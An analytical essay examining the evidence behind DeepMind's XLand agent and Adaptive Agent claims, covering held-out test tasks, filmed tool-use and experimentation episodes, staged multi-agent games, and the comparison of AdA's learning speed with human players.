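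The training filter probably made the problem worse, because it rejected tasks on which the agent did no better than a player acting at random. If the agent's actions had no effect on where its co-players went, goals about their position would rarely have passed the filter, and the agent would have had little chance to learn that it could influence them. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it resembles the one for the gap tasks, where the agent also failed at something its training barely rewarded.

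### Which levels the headline claim covers

In the abstract, Stooke and colleagues write that the agent can "score reward in every one of our humanly solvable evaluation levels". This refers to the sampled test set, where the agent scored on 95% of the tasks, and on 100% after the researchers excluded those they considered impossible.

The claim does not hold for the handmade tasks. The researchers call these evaluation tasks too, so a reader of the abstract could easily assume they are included. The researchers give no human scores for the six failures, but at least one, Make Follow Easy, is clearly solvable, because an agent learned to do it after extra training. DeepMind's public post is more precise, limiting the claim to procedurally generated tasks and excluding "a handful" that no person could have done either. "A handful" understates the number, since five percent of the 1,678 pairs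 is about 84, and five percent of the 11,746 tasks is nearly 590.

The researchers openly report the agent's failures on the hand-authored tasks in a separate section. But their broadest claim about the agent rests on the sampled tasks, where failure was easiest to excuse. Nobody had decided beforehand what a sampled task was for, so when the agent failed one, the researchers had to work out afterwards whether it was possible at all. Someone had built Make Follow around a co-player that made the task possible, so failing it counted against the agent.

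### Fine-tuning on the handmade tasks

Stooke and colleagues also fine-tuned the agent on a selection of the handmade tasks. They trained it on each one for another 100 million steps, which took about half an hour and was 0.05% of the 200 billion steps it had already trained for. They kept the set-up deliberately simple, without the task filter, the population of agents or any tuning for the individual task.

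The agent's reward increased on every task in the selection, and the average rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum. The starting average was well below the 65% for all 42 tasks.

The network trained from scratch reached about 9%, but it had very little training time. In another experiment, agents trained from scratch with the full method took 16 billion steps to score on 84% of tasks, 160 times as many as in the half-hour of fine-tuning. An agent with no experience has to learn to walk, recognise objects and read its goal before it can make progress on a difficult level. The comparison therefore shows that earlier training saves a great deal of time, but not that the levels are too hard to learn from scratch.

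The agent mastered Make Follow Easy through this fine-tuning, and Stooke and colleagues say it learned to coax the other player to the target floor. However, each XLand world always starts with the same layout and starting positions. Half an hour on a single level is enough to learn a fixed route to one floor, and a follower will come along whether or not the agent has learned anything about followers. Moving the target floor after fine-tuning would help show whether the agent had memorised a route or learned to lead. If it had memorised a route, it would walk to the old location, but if it had learned to lead, it would take the other player to the new one.

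## XLand's filmed episodes and staged games: how strong is the evidence for tool use, experimentation and cooperation?

The XLand agent's score on a task such as Make Follow does not show how the agent earned it, so Stooke and colleagues also studied how the agent plays. They analysed three episodes in detail and staged about half a million games between versions of one agent from different points in its training. Their abstract lists four behaviours: trial-and-error experimentation, simple tool use, switching between options, and cooperation. The evidence for each of the first three comes mainly from one episode, and the researchers do not report how often the agent succeeds over repeated attempts at any of those episodes.

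Alongside the pictures from each episode, they plot the agent's value estimate. This is the network's running prediction of the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

V = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ],  γ = 0.99

Here r_t is the reward t steps from now. XLand runs at 7.5 steps per second, so a reward ten seconds away counts for about 47% of an immediate one, and a reward a minute away for about 1%. A jump in the estimate therefore means the network predicts a reward soon, whatever the reason.

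### Switching between options

In the first episode, the agent's goal had three options, including putting a black pyramid on an orange floor and putting the same pyramid near a yellow sphere. At the start the agent could see the pyramid and the floor, but the sphere was behind it. It grabbed the pyramid and looked for a way to the floor, and its value estimate for the whole goal stayed close to its estimate for the floor option. About 2.5 seconds in, it saw the sphere. Its estimates for the sphere option and the whole goal rose sharply, and it carried the pyramid to the sphere. It then kept both objects in view.

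Stooke and colleagues describe this as "hinting at intentional decisions". But they had designed the network to switch in this way. It makes a separate value estimate for each option, and training pushes these estimates to obey a simple rule, that a goal with several options is worth at least as much as the best of them:

V(whole goal) ≥ max over options i of V(option i)

If one option's estimate rises above the estimate for the whole goal, the network shifts its internal state towards the state it would have if that option were its only goal. The graph shows this mechanism working as intended. The researchers checked the rule over many episodes and found that the estimates satisfied it about 90% of the time. This check is better evidence than the film that the mechanism works in general, but it concerns the agent's predictions, not its actions.

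The switch was also easy. The agent was already holding the pyramid, which both options required, so it only had to carry the pyramid somewhere else. An agent that headed for whichever target looked easiest to reach would have behaved the same way. The episode would have been more impressive if the agent had needed to drop one object and go back for another.

### A slab in place of a ramp

The second episode takes place in the kind of world that XLand's generator cannot produce. The agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp leading up to it. It first moved around the raised block as if looking for a ramp, then began to throw objects about. Around five seconds in, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor, and the agent used its freeze gadget to hold the slab in place. A moment later, the pyramid was in the agent's view with the slab leading up to it,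 and the agent's value estimate rose sharply. It walked up the slab and reached the pyramid.

Stooke and colleagues offer two explanations for the throwing. The agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it may have a general habit of moving things around when it does not know what to do. Neither explanation involves a plan to build a ramp. They interpret the later rise in the agent's value estimate as a sign that it understood it had found a solution. But any agent trained in XLand should predict a reward when it sees its target at the top of a ramp-like shape, regardless of how that shape was formed.

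The freeze is the best evidence of tool use in the episode, because a slab balanced on an edge could easily slip. If the agent froze the slab because it recognised a ramp, its value estimate should have risen by the time it fired the gadget. The researchers describe the rise as coming afterwards. The gap is only a moment, and the estimate may lag behind the agent's actions, but the order also fits an agent that freezes objects fairly indiscriminately. The researchers do not say how often it froze objects that were no use as ramps.

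The slab is the only one of XLand's four shapes that never appears in a goal, so the agent had no practice at fetching slabs as a goal and is less likely to have picked one up out of habit. But an agent throwing everything within reach would also have thrown the slab, so the choice of object does not establish that the agent was using it as a tool.

The researchers also note that the network's activations late in this episode resembled those at the end of the pyramid episode, which they call a "content" state. For such readings they use groups of activations that match facts like "the agent is in a rewarding state" with a balanced accuracy of just over 75%. The readings are informative across many episodes, but any single one could easily be wrong.

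### The dispute over tool use

Readers soon noticed that DeepMind's videos did not match the paper's list of results. Several clips showed agents using ramps and other methods to reach otherwise inaccessible places, but the paper's table has a cross for Tool Use Climb 1. In a 2021 LessWrong thread, *Did they or didn't they learn tool use*, one reader wrote that the ramp-building impressed them most, but wondered whether DeepMind had cherry-picked it.

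The person who asked later suggested that there was a typo, because a chart in DeepMind's public post seemed to show some zero-shot reward on a "tool use" task. Someone else pointed to the passage where the researchers say the agent fails when it has to build several ramps. Commenters in the thread settled on the guess that the agent can sometimes build one ramp but not more. Nobody who replied identified themselves as an author of the paper.

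That guess may be right about the agent, but it does not explain the table. The description of Tool Use Climb 1 mentions "a higher floor", which sounds like a job for one ramp. The chart does not settle it either, because its bar could refer to Tool Use Gap 1, on which the agent did score. Two explanations remain plausible:

- The table has an error, perhaps a cross in the wrong row.
- The filmed world is a different task from Tool Use Climb 1, or the agent succeeded on film but not in the attempts that counted for the table.

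The table records whether the agent "ever" reached a rewarding state, so if the film and the table cover the same task and agent, one success should have been enough for a tick.

The clips do establish that the agent used an object as a ramp more than once. They say little about how reliably it can do so, because nobody knows how many attempts DeepMind recorded. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 200 attempts with a probability of about 87%:

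1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

DeepMind was cautious about attributing intentions to its agents. In its announcement, reproduced in part in the LessWrong thread *DeepMind: Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, it wrote that the behaviours "often appear to be accidental" but occur consistently. Consistency would be good evidence against cherry-picking, but readers need a success rate to judge how consistent the behaviours are, and the results on the tool-use tasks are mixed.

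### Three cubes in an open room

The third episode is the main evidence for experimentation. The agent was in a big room with only three cubes within reach, and its goal was:

```
near(black cube, purple cube)
  AND near(yellow cube, purple cube)
  AND NOT near(black cube, yellow cube)
```

The agent began by bringing the cubes together. At around ten seconds it looked at the result, in which the black and yellow cubes were too close to each other, and started to rearrange the cubes. It kept rearranging and looking at them until around fifty seconds, when it reached an arrangement that satisfied the goal, looked again and left the cubes alone. Stooke and colleagues say that the agent "stumbles upon" this arrangement, and suggest that playing with objects and checking the result could be its fallback when it does not understand a task well enough to solve it directly.

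"Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" describes the solution as a line with the purple cube in the middle, and argues that the puzzle is much harder than it looks. Three statements can be true or false in eight combinations, one of which earns a reward. But most random arrangements of three cubes in a large room leave them far apart, so they succeed much less often than one time in eight.

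The odds improve greatly once the cubes are together. The black and yellow cubes do not need to be in line with the purple one; they only need to be within a metre of it and more than a metre from each other. If the cubes were points, and the agent dropped the black and yellow ones at random spots within a metre of the purple one, it would satisfy the goal about 41% of the time:

3√3 / 4π ≈ 0.41

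Real cubes have width and the agent drops them clumsily, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, random shuffling around the purple cube would probably solve the puzzle within a few tries. The agent needed about forty seconds of shuffling to solve it, so the film is no evidence that it had worked out the right order.

The agent's stopping is more interesting, because it does not receive its reward as an input and so would have had to recognise from what it saw that the goal was satisfied. The researchers' analysis of 180,000 moments of play suggests that the network usually encodes whether the goal is satisfied. In this episode, however, the agent's value estimate stayed low even after it succeeded. It may have recognised the arrangement without expecting it to last, or it may have stopped for some other reason, and one stop is not enough to tell which.

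Commenters in the *DeepMind* thread disagreed about how significant such behaviour is. One thought the agent was trying vaguely relevant things at random until something worked, which requires it to recognise success but not to plan. Another replied that even this is fairly hard for a deep-learning agent to learn, since it has to choose appropriate objects, experiment randomly only when it has no better idea, and stop as soon as something works. The cube episode is a weak test of whether the agent can choose appropriate objects, because the only objects within reach were the three named in the goal.

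The agent's training may also explain why it shuffles and then stops. The reward for switching the goal on and off taught the first two generations to keep changing things, and later generations imitated their predecessors only in certain situations. In the appendix, Stooke and colleagues give the imitation penalty at each step as:

(1 − r_(t−1)) × (difference between the new agent's policy and the old agent's)

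Training rewarded something very close to moving objects around until a reward arrived and then stopping. The penalty was zero if the agent had just earned a reward, so a new agent was pushed to copy the old agent's busy behaviour only when it was not earning one. Under the ordinary reward of the later generations, moving things after a success could also only reduce the agent's reward.

The habit is still useful, because a general method of looking for rewards is what one would want an agent to carry over to new tasks. But "experimentation" suggests something more deliberate than the film justifies, since an experimenter would use each failure to choose the next arrangement. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team makes the stronger claim that a later agent shows "hypothesis-driven exploration".

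### Hide and seek between 13 versions of one agent

For the staged games, Stooke and colleagues saved 13 copies of a fifth-generation agent at intervals of 10 billion training steps. They paired every copy with itself and every other copy, in both roles, for a total of 169 pairings. The agent had trained only with co-players from earlier generations, so all these partners were new to it, but they were versions of the same agent and probably shared many of its habits.

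In hide and seek, each pairing of agent versions played once in each of 1,000 test worlds. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, and there was no sign that the agent lost the ability to beat earlier versions. This is good evidence that the agent kept improving at the game in a way that did not depend on a particular map. With 1,000 worlds, the average share of time that the seeker can see the hider should be accurate to within about three percentage points for each pairing.

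The researchers also report a back-and-forth between hiders and seekers. They calculated the Nash equilibrium, a mix of versions for each role that neither side could improve on by switching. At first the best hiders were the newest versions, while the best seeker was still the first. Later the seekers improved while the hiders did not, and the lead changed several more times. This resembles an arms race, although the versions never trained against one another. I am wary of reading much into each change, because an equilibrium can shift from one version to another when their scores differ only slightly.

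Stooke and colleagues excluded this game from training but not the goal of seeing the other player, and they suggest that the agent learned hiding and seeking from that goal and other parts of its training. The results from the 1,000 worlds are therefore strong evidence that the agent can combine familiar skills when goals are paired in a new way, but not that it can work out an unfamiliar game.

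### Avoiding conflict in a single world

In the second game, the agent earns a reward if either a purple or a yellow sphere is on the orange floor, while the other player earns one if the yellow sphere is on the grey floor. Taking the purple sphere avoids competing for the yellow one. Both spheres are equally far away and the players can see all the target floors from the start, so neither distance nor exploration should affect the choice.

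As training went on, the agent chose the purple sphere more often when playing with a copy of itself, although its average reward did not clearly rise. The earliest version kept competing for the yellow sphere and earned less as its opponents became more experienced.

Stooke and colleagues say in the main text that they tested every pairing in 1,000 different worlds, but in the appendix they specify that for this game they played one world 1,000 times per pairing. The purple sphere was therefore on the same side every time. If the agent had come to prefer purple, or that side, the results could look the same as growing conflict avoidance. Swapping the spheres in half of the episodes would help distinguish these explanations, whereas running more episodes in the same world would not.

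Another possibility is that later versions are faster. If the other player gets to the yellow sphere first, the agent may take purple because it is the only one left. The earliest version's results count somewhat against this, since it kept competing with fast opponents and losing. But that version may have been too inexperienced to switch to purple once the yellow sphere was gone.

### Chicken without the temptation

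The third game is meant to reproduce Chicken, a dilemma from game theory in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, but both do badly if neither gives way. In XLand, a player cooperates by pursuing an option that requires the other player to see a yellow pyramid. A player defects by pursuing one of two options that require it to see the pyramid while the other player does not. Each option also includes conditions about other objects. The players cannot both defect successfully at the same moment, because each would have to be the only one who sees the pyramid.

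Stooke and colleagues give payoffs that match the game Chicken, but each payoff is the number of rewarding options a player has. A player's reward in XLand never exceeds 1 per time step, however many options are satisfied. The last column below shows the payoffs with that limit applied.

| First player, second player | Payoffs in the paper | Most each can earn per step |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
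| Cooperate, defect | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Defect, defect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With the limit applied, a player can't earn more by defecting. Against a cooperator, a player can earn 1 either way, while against a defector, a player earns 1 by cooperating and nothing by defecting. The only practical advantage of defecting is that there are two ways to do it, which may make it easier in some worlds.

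The researchers found that, as training went on, the agent cooperated more with a copy of itself and defected more against very early versions. Each pairing again played once in each of 1,000 worlds, so both trends are probably real. The researchers suggest that cooperation needs two capable players, and the rules of the game support this. The cooperative option gives a reward only while the other player is looking at the pyramid. An inexperienced player may rarely do that, which makes defecting the easier way to earn a reward.

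None of this requires the agent to give anything up for its partner. The results support the claim that it learned to choose an option suited to its partner, or at least that better players end up cooperating more often. They are poor evidence about what it would do if defecting earned more reward.

### Changing the goal in mid-episode

In the goal-change test on 500 sampled tasks, the agent scored almost the same whether it kept its memory or had it wiped when its goal changed. Stooke and colleagues take this to show that the agent is robust to changes of goal. Their appendix says this is probably because the part of the network that remembers earlier observations receives no information about the goal, which enters only at a later stage. The old goal could therefore affect the agent's memory only through what the agent had seen while pursuing it.

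The result follows largely from how the researchers built the network, so the agent did not have to learn to drop an old goal. That makes the result less surprising but perhaps more dependable. A network that stored its goal in memory might well do worse on the same test.

After the goal changed, the agent with its memory intact scored no better than the one starting afresh, even though it had already had a full minute to look around the world. A person in that position would probably reach the second target faster than someone who had just arrived. The tasks may have been too simple for memory to matter. Otherwise, either the agent remembered little that was useful, or some confusion from the old goal cancelled out the benefit of knowing the layout.

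### One episode, one world and a thousand worlds

The number of games matters less than what varies between them. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how often an agent shows some behaviour across many worlds. If she tests it in W worlds, with E episodes in each, her typical error is roughly:

error = √( σ_world² / W + σ_episode² / (W × E) )

Here σ_world measures how much the behaviour differs between worlds, and σ_episode measures how much it differs between episodes in the same world. With made-up but reasonable values of 20 and 30 percentage points respectively, the three designs compare as follows.

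| Design | Worlds | Episodes per world | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One film | 1 | 1 | 36 points |
| Conflict avoidance | 1 | 1,000 | 20 points |
| Hide and seek, Chicken | 1,000 | 1 | 1 point |

Playing one world 1,000 times averages out the luck of individual episodes, but the result still reflects that world's peculiarities. The filmed episodes are weaker evidence than the table suggests, because researchers chose them after seeing what happened. Even a test with a small statistical error may not measure what its name implies. Chicken has one of the most precise designs here, but it is a weak test of cooperation because it gives players no temptation to defect.

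All 13 versions also come from a single training run, so another agent trained in the same way might not have become more inclined to avoid conflict. Checking this would have meant repeating the very expensive training.

The agent chooses its actions partly at random, so it would not play the same world identically each time. Running the filmed tasks again would have taken little time. During training, each agent got through about 50,000 steps per second. At that speed, 100 attempts at the slab task, each lasting 900 steps, would have taken about two seconds.

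## The Adaptive Agent's probe tasks and the comparison with human players (2023)

The filmed XLand episodes did not show whether the agent experiments or only moves objects around until it gets a reward. DeepMind's next version of XLand required experiments because many of its tasks depend on rules that the player cannot see. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes the Adaptive Agent (AdA), which was trained in this version and tested on 58 hand-authored probes. One hundred people also played the 30 single-player probes. The abstract's claim that AdA can adapt to new 3D problems "as quickly as humans" is broader than the comparison supports.

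### Rules that transform objects

XLand 2.0 keeps the walled worlds, coloured objects and first-person view of the original, and adds production rules. Each rule has a condition and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects named in it disappear and the new ones appear. A rule might read:

```
near(yellow sphere, black cube)  ->  purple cube
```

Each goal is now a single statement, such as hold(me, purple cube), or its negation, and the designers dropped all statements about floors. The difficulty lies in the rules, because the object in the goal often does not exist at the start and the player has to use the rules to make it.

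To build a training game, the generator picks a goal and then adds a chain of one to four rules that must fire to produce the objects in the goal. It scatters up to ten distractor objects around the world and adds dead-end rules, which can use up something the player needs. Finally, it hides some information at random. It may hide a rule completely, so the player knows only that the rule exists. It may hide one object wherever it occurs in the rules. It may also hide a relation, so the player knows which two objects matter but not whether they have to touch.

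### Learning across trials

A trial in XLand 2.0 lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets to its starting arrangement, except for the direction the agent faces, and the agent tries again with its memory intact. An episode consists of one to six trials in training and up to 13 in tests. The network's weights stay fixed during a test, so the agent must keep everything it learns about a task in its memory. Unlike the original XLand agent, AdA also receives its most recent reward as an input, so it can tell which of its actions led to reward.

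To measure learning, the team runs separate episodes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials and compares the reward in the last trial of each. All these tests are zero-shot, although the team uses the term only for single-trial episodes.

This changes what a probe measures. The original XLand probes tested skills that the agent already had when it arrived. If a probe's rules are hidden, a good score on the first trial is partly luck, and the interesting quantity is how much the score rises afterwards. A probe called 3 Spheres Jumbled illustrates this well. Picking up one of three spheres creates the goal object, and the trial is so short that the player can reach only one of them. The chance of choosing the right sphere in the last trial depends on what the player remembers:

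| What the player remembers | 1 trial | 2 trials | 3 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A sphere that worked | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| Also the spheres that failed | 33% | 67% | 100% |

Any rise above 33% shows learning, but only the last row describes a player who eliminates possibilities. The team does not report how often AdA repeats a failed choice, a number that would distinguish the second row from the third.

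Another result is slight evidence against the idea that AdA experiments deliberately. AdA can see how many trials remain, yet on the sampled test tasks its first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial or eight. A careful experimenter with eight trials might give up some reward in the first to learn more. The team suggests that this may never be worthwhile in XLand, or that training discouraged it by rewarding the agent in every trial and giving early rewards more weight.

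### The 58 probes

The appendix describes each probe in a few sentences. Grouped by what the player mainly has to do, they divide as follows.

| Single-player probes | Number |
|---|---|
| Finding out which objects to combine, often among dead ends | 9 |
| Finding an object or remembering where it is | 5 |
| Carrying out a long chain of combinations | 5 |
| Moving objects when the usual way of lifting them fails | 4 |
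| Keeping objects apart or safe from each other | 3 |
| Choosing which place to check when there is time for only one | 2 |
| Keeping an existing reward by leaving things alone | 2 |

| Two-player probes | Number |
|---|---|
| Two-player versions of single-player probes | 8 |
| Kitchens modelled on the video game Overcooked | 6 |
| Bringing many objects to a particular place or player | 5 |
| Making something that needs both players | 4 |
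| Acting when only one player can see the rules | 3 |
| Passing objects over a wall | 2 |

The 30 single-player probes are not 30 independent pieces of evidence, because many are variants of each other and together they come from about 19 distinct ideas. The variants do help with diagnosis. For example, Irreversible Production has one version with hidden rules and one with visible rules. If an agent fails only the hidden version, it can apply the rules but not discover them. If it fails both, it may have trouble handling the objects.

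The four probes called Same Signature are the best designed for isolating learning. They share one layout and one goal, and each has three hidden rules, so they look identical at the start. In one, bringing two objects of the same colour together is enough. In another, the player must trigger all three rules. In the third, two of the rules are dead ends. In the last, the player must destroy a black sphere before making the goal object, or the two will destroy each other. No fixed opening works well on all four, so an agent that does well across them must have used what happened in earlier trials.

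### What the team held out

The team checked each probe against the training pool and replaced it if the pool contained the same combination of goal and production rules. The single-player agent's pool held 25 billion tasks, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. As in the original XLand, close variants of the probes could remain in the pool.

The check means very little for the five navigation and memory probes. They have no production rules, while every generated game has at least one, so they would pass automatically even though almost every training task involves finding an object and walking to it.

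The team also used the probes to choose its training settings. It ranked candidate agents by their median probe score at each number of trials, placing one agent above another only if it did at least as well at every number and better at some. The winning settings produced the agent that the team compared with people on the same 30 single-player probes. AdA never trained on the probes, but they influenced its training, so they are less independent than "held-out" suggests. The effect may be small, since the team describes its tuning as minimal. Using a second set of probes only for the final evaluation would have avoided the problem.

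### Wrong Pair Disappears, step by step

In Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world contains no black cube. Two hidden rules are at work:

```
touching(A, B)  ->  black cube
touching(C, B)  ->  nothing
```

The player has to find out which objects are A, B and C. The world has drops that the player cannot climb back up and many places where the view is blocked, so even fetching two objects takes some effort.

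In the team's example, AdA combines the wrong pair of objects in its first trial. Both vanish, so AdA can no longer get the black cube and scores 0. After 20 seconds the world resets. AdA combines the right pair in the second trial and scores 13, then does so more efficiently in the third and scores 16. With eight trials, its average score in the last one comes close to that of an agent fine-tuned on the probes.

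The team calls the early behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration". AdA does learn here, because only its memory differs between the first trial and the third. But an agent that simply avoided combinations that had failed and repeated one that had worked would produce the same sequence without considering what the rules might be.

A variant of the probe could test the stronger claim. In the partly hidden version, the player sees both rules, but numbered question marks replace the input objects, and one of the numbers appears in both rules. With six kinds of object, there are 15 possible pairs. After one pair vanishes, 14 are left to try, but a player who reads the rules can narrow these to 8, because the right pair must include exactly one of the two vanished objects. If AdA concentrated on those 8 pairs after a failure in the partly hidden version, but not in the fully hidden one, that would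 be good evidence that it draws inferences from the rules. The team does not report such a comparison.

This probe is similar to AdA's training games and differs mainly in its layout and particular rules. The generated games also have hidden rules and dead ends, although their dead ends always leave a distractor object behind and this one leaves nothing. Success shows that AdA can learn new rules of a familiar type without changing its weights, which is still a real achievement.

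### Three harder probes

Irreversible Production extends the same idea to a solution that takes three rules instead of one, with several dead ends. A mistake at the third step wastes the first two, and the player learns nothing about the later steps from a trial that goes wrong early. This type of difficulty is again familiar, because the generator chooses chain lengths of one to four with equal probability, so about a quarter of its games need exactly three rules.

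Push, Don't Lift differs much more from the training tasks. The player has to bring cubes together, but two hidden rules destroy any object the player lifts, so the player must push the cubes with the avatar's body. According to the team, the vast majority of training tasks require lifting, so the agent has to give up a habit that almost always works in training. The test is fair because the player gets repeated trials, and can try something else after the reset if lifting destroys a cube. A second version adds many distractor objects. Comparing the two versions helps to show whether an agent fails because it cannot find the pushing solution or because other things to try distract it.

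In Small Workstation, eight objects lie close to the player on top of a tall plateau. The player must trigger five rules, some of them more than once, and an object touched too hard can fall off the edge. Generated games never need a chain of more than four rules, so this chain is longer than any required in training. A low score could come from either the length of the chain or the careful handling the objects need. In the version with visible rules, the player does not have to discover the recipe but must still carry out the whole chain without knocking anything down.

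### How people played the probes

The team recruited 100 players through an internal crowdsourcing pool and paid them for their time. Players first completed 23 practice tasks of increasing difficulty to learn the controls and the mechanics of XLand. They then played all 30 single-player probes in an order that varied by player and kept similar probes apart.

Human players remember earlier episodes, so each player attempted a given probe only once, in an episode of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials. Each point on the human learning curve therefore comes from a different group of people. Technical problems ended 3.4% of the 3,000 episodes early, leaving about 19 players, and never fewer than 17, for each combination of probe and number of trials.

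The conditions for people and AdA differed in several ways.

| Condition | People | AdA |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier practice in XLand | 23 tasks | 100 billion steps |
| View | 800 × 600 pixels | 96 × 72 pixels |
| Reading the goal and rules | Unlimited time before each trial | No extra time |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard over a network, with occasional lag | Direct |
| Memory of earlier probes | Kept | Wiped |
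| Runs per probe and number of trials | About 19 | 50 |

The largest difference by far between AdA and the human players is the amount of practice. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than 400 years of play at 7.5 steps per second. People bring a lifetime of handling objects, so the two kinds of experience are hard to compare, but the claim that AdA adapts "as quickly" as humans can only refer to learning after this practice.

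Some of the other differences helped the human players. They could think for as long as they liked before each trial without that time counting, and they could carry what they learned from one probe to the next. Each player had their own probe order, which spread this second benefit evenly over the probes but did not remove it from the average. The lag and the mouse controls put people at a disadvantage, especially on probes that require precise movement.

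### Two ways of normalising the scores

As with the sampled tasks in the original XLand, the team divided each result by a reference value:

score(task, k) = reward in trial k / best last-trial reward of a fine-tuned AdA

The team made the reference agent by training an earlier copy of AdA on the probes until it stopped improving. The team then took the median of the 30 scores.

Both medians rose with the number of trials. People and AdA also improved on most individual probes, and the team reports that AdA improved at least as fast as people did, especially over the first few trials. The comparison ends at eight trials because none of the human players played 13.

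The comparison with human players used the median score, which can hide many failures. With 30 probes, the median depends only on the 15th and 16th scores in the ranking, so AdA could score zero on 14 probes and have the same median. On its 1,000 sampled test tasks, the team usually reports the 20th percentile, to measure how many tasks the agent covers instead of how well it does on a typical one. The two measures can differ widely. According to the conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, AdA's 20th percentile on the sampled tasks rose from only 0.04 after one trial to 0.61 after 13, while the share of tasks with a score above 0.8 rose from 40% to 72%.

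The team then normalised the medians again, separately for people and for AdA, to correct for systematic differences such as the network lag. According to the first version of the paper, the team divided each curve by its own maximum. According to the conference version, it also subtracted the minimum. Both methods remove the level of performance and leave only the shape of the curve. Suppose one player's median goes from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4 and another's from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.8. Dividing by the maximum turns both into 0.5, 0.75 and 1, although the second player scored twice as much throughout.

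AdA's adjusted curve lies above the human one, and the team concludes that AdA improves on a timescale at least as short as people's. This is a fair description of the shape of the two median curves, but a curve can reach its own maximum early either because the player learns fast or because the player soon runs out of things it can learn.

Results for single probes are also noisier for people than for AdA. The standard deviation of one AdA run was as high as 0.43 on some probes, so the average of 50 runs had a standard error of at most 0.06. If people's scores varied by the same amount, the average of 19 people would have a standard error of up to 0.10. Different people probably vary more than repeated runs of one agent.

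### Where people and AdA differed most

The team charts the results for every probe, but its text singles out two on which only one side succeeded.

People could solve the probe task Spacer Tool, but AdA never did. The player has to bring two objects together, but lifting either object or touching it with the avatar's body destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. According to the team, needing to use one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand. Lack of practice may not fully explain the failure, because an agent the team fine-tuned on the probes also failed. An agent that never finds the solution by chance gets no reward to learn from, however long it trains.

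AdA succeeded at Small Workstation when all the rules were visible, but the human players did not. The team thinks the complex controls were probably the reason. The result is weak evidence of how fast people learn, because the players could read the recipe before they started and then had to carry it out with a mouse over a network.

Neither of these probes really compares speeds of learning. AdA failed to learn Spacer Tool at all, and on Small Workstation people probably knew what to do but could not do it. Spacer Tool also exposes a weakness in the scoring, which divides by the reference agent's reward. This makes no sense if that agent earns nothing on a probe, and the team does not explain how it scored people who succeeded there. Using the median at least limits the influence of such a case.

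AdA had another kind of failure on two memory probes that share a layout and differ only in their goal. In both, the player can see a cube at the start, loses sight of it and then has to choose between two paths, with a yellow cube to the right and a black cube to the left. When it had few trials, AdA scored lower on the probe with the yellow cube as its goal, and the team suspects that training left it with a preference for black cubes or for turning left.

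This makes the agent's success on the black version ambiguous as well. The probes are named after object permanence, but an agent that always turns left would pass the black version without remembering anything. The team noticed the bias because they wrote a mirrored pair, since the black version alone would have suggested that the agent remembered. Two more versions with the cubes swapped would show whether the agent prefers a colour or a direction.

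The phrase "as quickly as humans" therefore needs qualification. After an enormous amount of practice in the same family of worlds, AdA improved over one to eight trials about as fast as people who had trained briefly. This comparison uses the median across 30 probes, which AdA's developers wrote and also used to choose its settings. The result is impressive because most reinforcement-learning agents need many thousands of attempts to learn a new task. But people can solve some problems in a few trials that AdA does not solve at all. *Human-Timescale Adaptation* words the claim most carefully in its introduction, which calls the timescale "comparable to that of trained human players".

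### Two players and a wall

For the two-player probes, the team trained a separate agent on an equal mixture of single-player and two-player tasks. The two players always share a goal, so these probes don't test competition. In training, the agent's partners came from a pool that began with a player that acted at random and gained a copy of the agent every 500 million steps.

In Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly, an opaque wall separates the players, and each can see only their own half of the world. Two of the three objects they start with are frozen in place. To make the goal object, the players must pass three objects over the wall in a particular order. When AdA played with a copy of itself, its score rose with the number of trials, and the two copies settled into a routine of making objects and passing them over the wall.

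Frozen objects were common in the two-player training tasks. Worlds divided in two were probably much rarer and may never have occurred, because the team built its worlds with the original XLand procedure, which keeps the playable area connected. If the procedure still enforced this, AdA would never have trained in a world where it could not reach its partner, and passing objects over a wall would be a new use of skills learned elsewhere.

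There is little evidence on the other two-player probes. The team plots AdA's scores on only two of the 28, the other being Irreversible Production for Two, and no people played any of the 28. On the plotted probes, AdA always played with a copy of itself, so the results do not show whether it can coordinate with an unfamiliar partner.

The team's claim that the agents divide the work is based mainly on sampled tasks. Of the 1,000 two-player test tasks, the team chose 216 that one player could solve alone. AdA did far better on these with a copy of itself than with a partner that acted at random. Some of the difference could come from harm done by the random partner, which may knock objects away or trigger a dead end. A partner that stands still would have been a better baseline.

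### What demonstrations reveal about the failures

The team also tested whether AdA can learn from a demonstration. A fine-tuned agent controlled the avatar in the first trial while AdA received the observations as usual. AdA then played the remaining trials itself. Its training had included no expert demonstrations.

The demonstration raised AdA's median score on the 30 single-player probes at every number of trials, though not to the demonstrator's level, and lowered its score on only one probe. It worked best on short routes and on probes that need one or two rules. With three or more rules, AdA tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. Irreversible Production was an exception, which AdA played optimally after the demonstration, perhaps because the objects for the last step lie close together.

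The demonstration did not help on Navigation: Find the Cube, where the cube lies at the end of a long winding path. The team thinks the demonstration was probably too long to fit in AdA's memory. This is doubtful, at least for the trial right after the demonstration, because no trial lasts more than 300 steps and the network directly stores the last 300 steps. AdA may have had the route in memory but been unable to follow it.

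Demonstrations also help to explain why an agent fails a probe. If it only lacks a piece of information, showing it the solution should be enough. The team tested this with expert human play on six probes, chosen to include some where earlier demonstrations had worked and some where they had failed. On the yellow-cube probe, AdA scored close to the maximum in the trials that followed and did better than the human demonstrator. Evidently it could already reach the yellow cube but had been going the wrong way.

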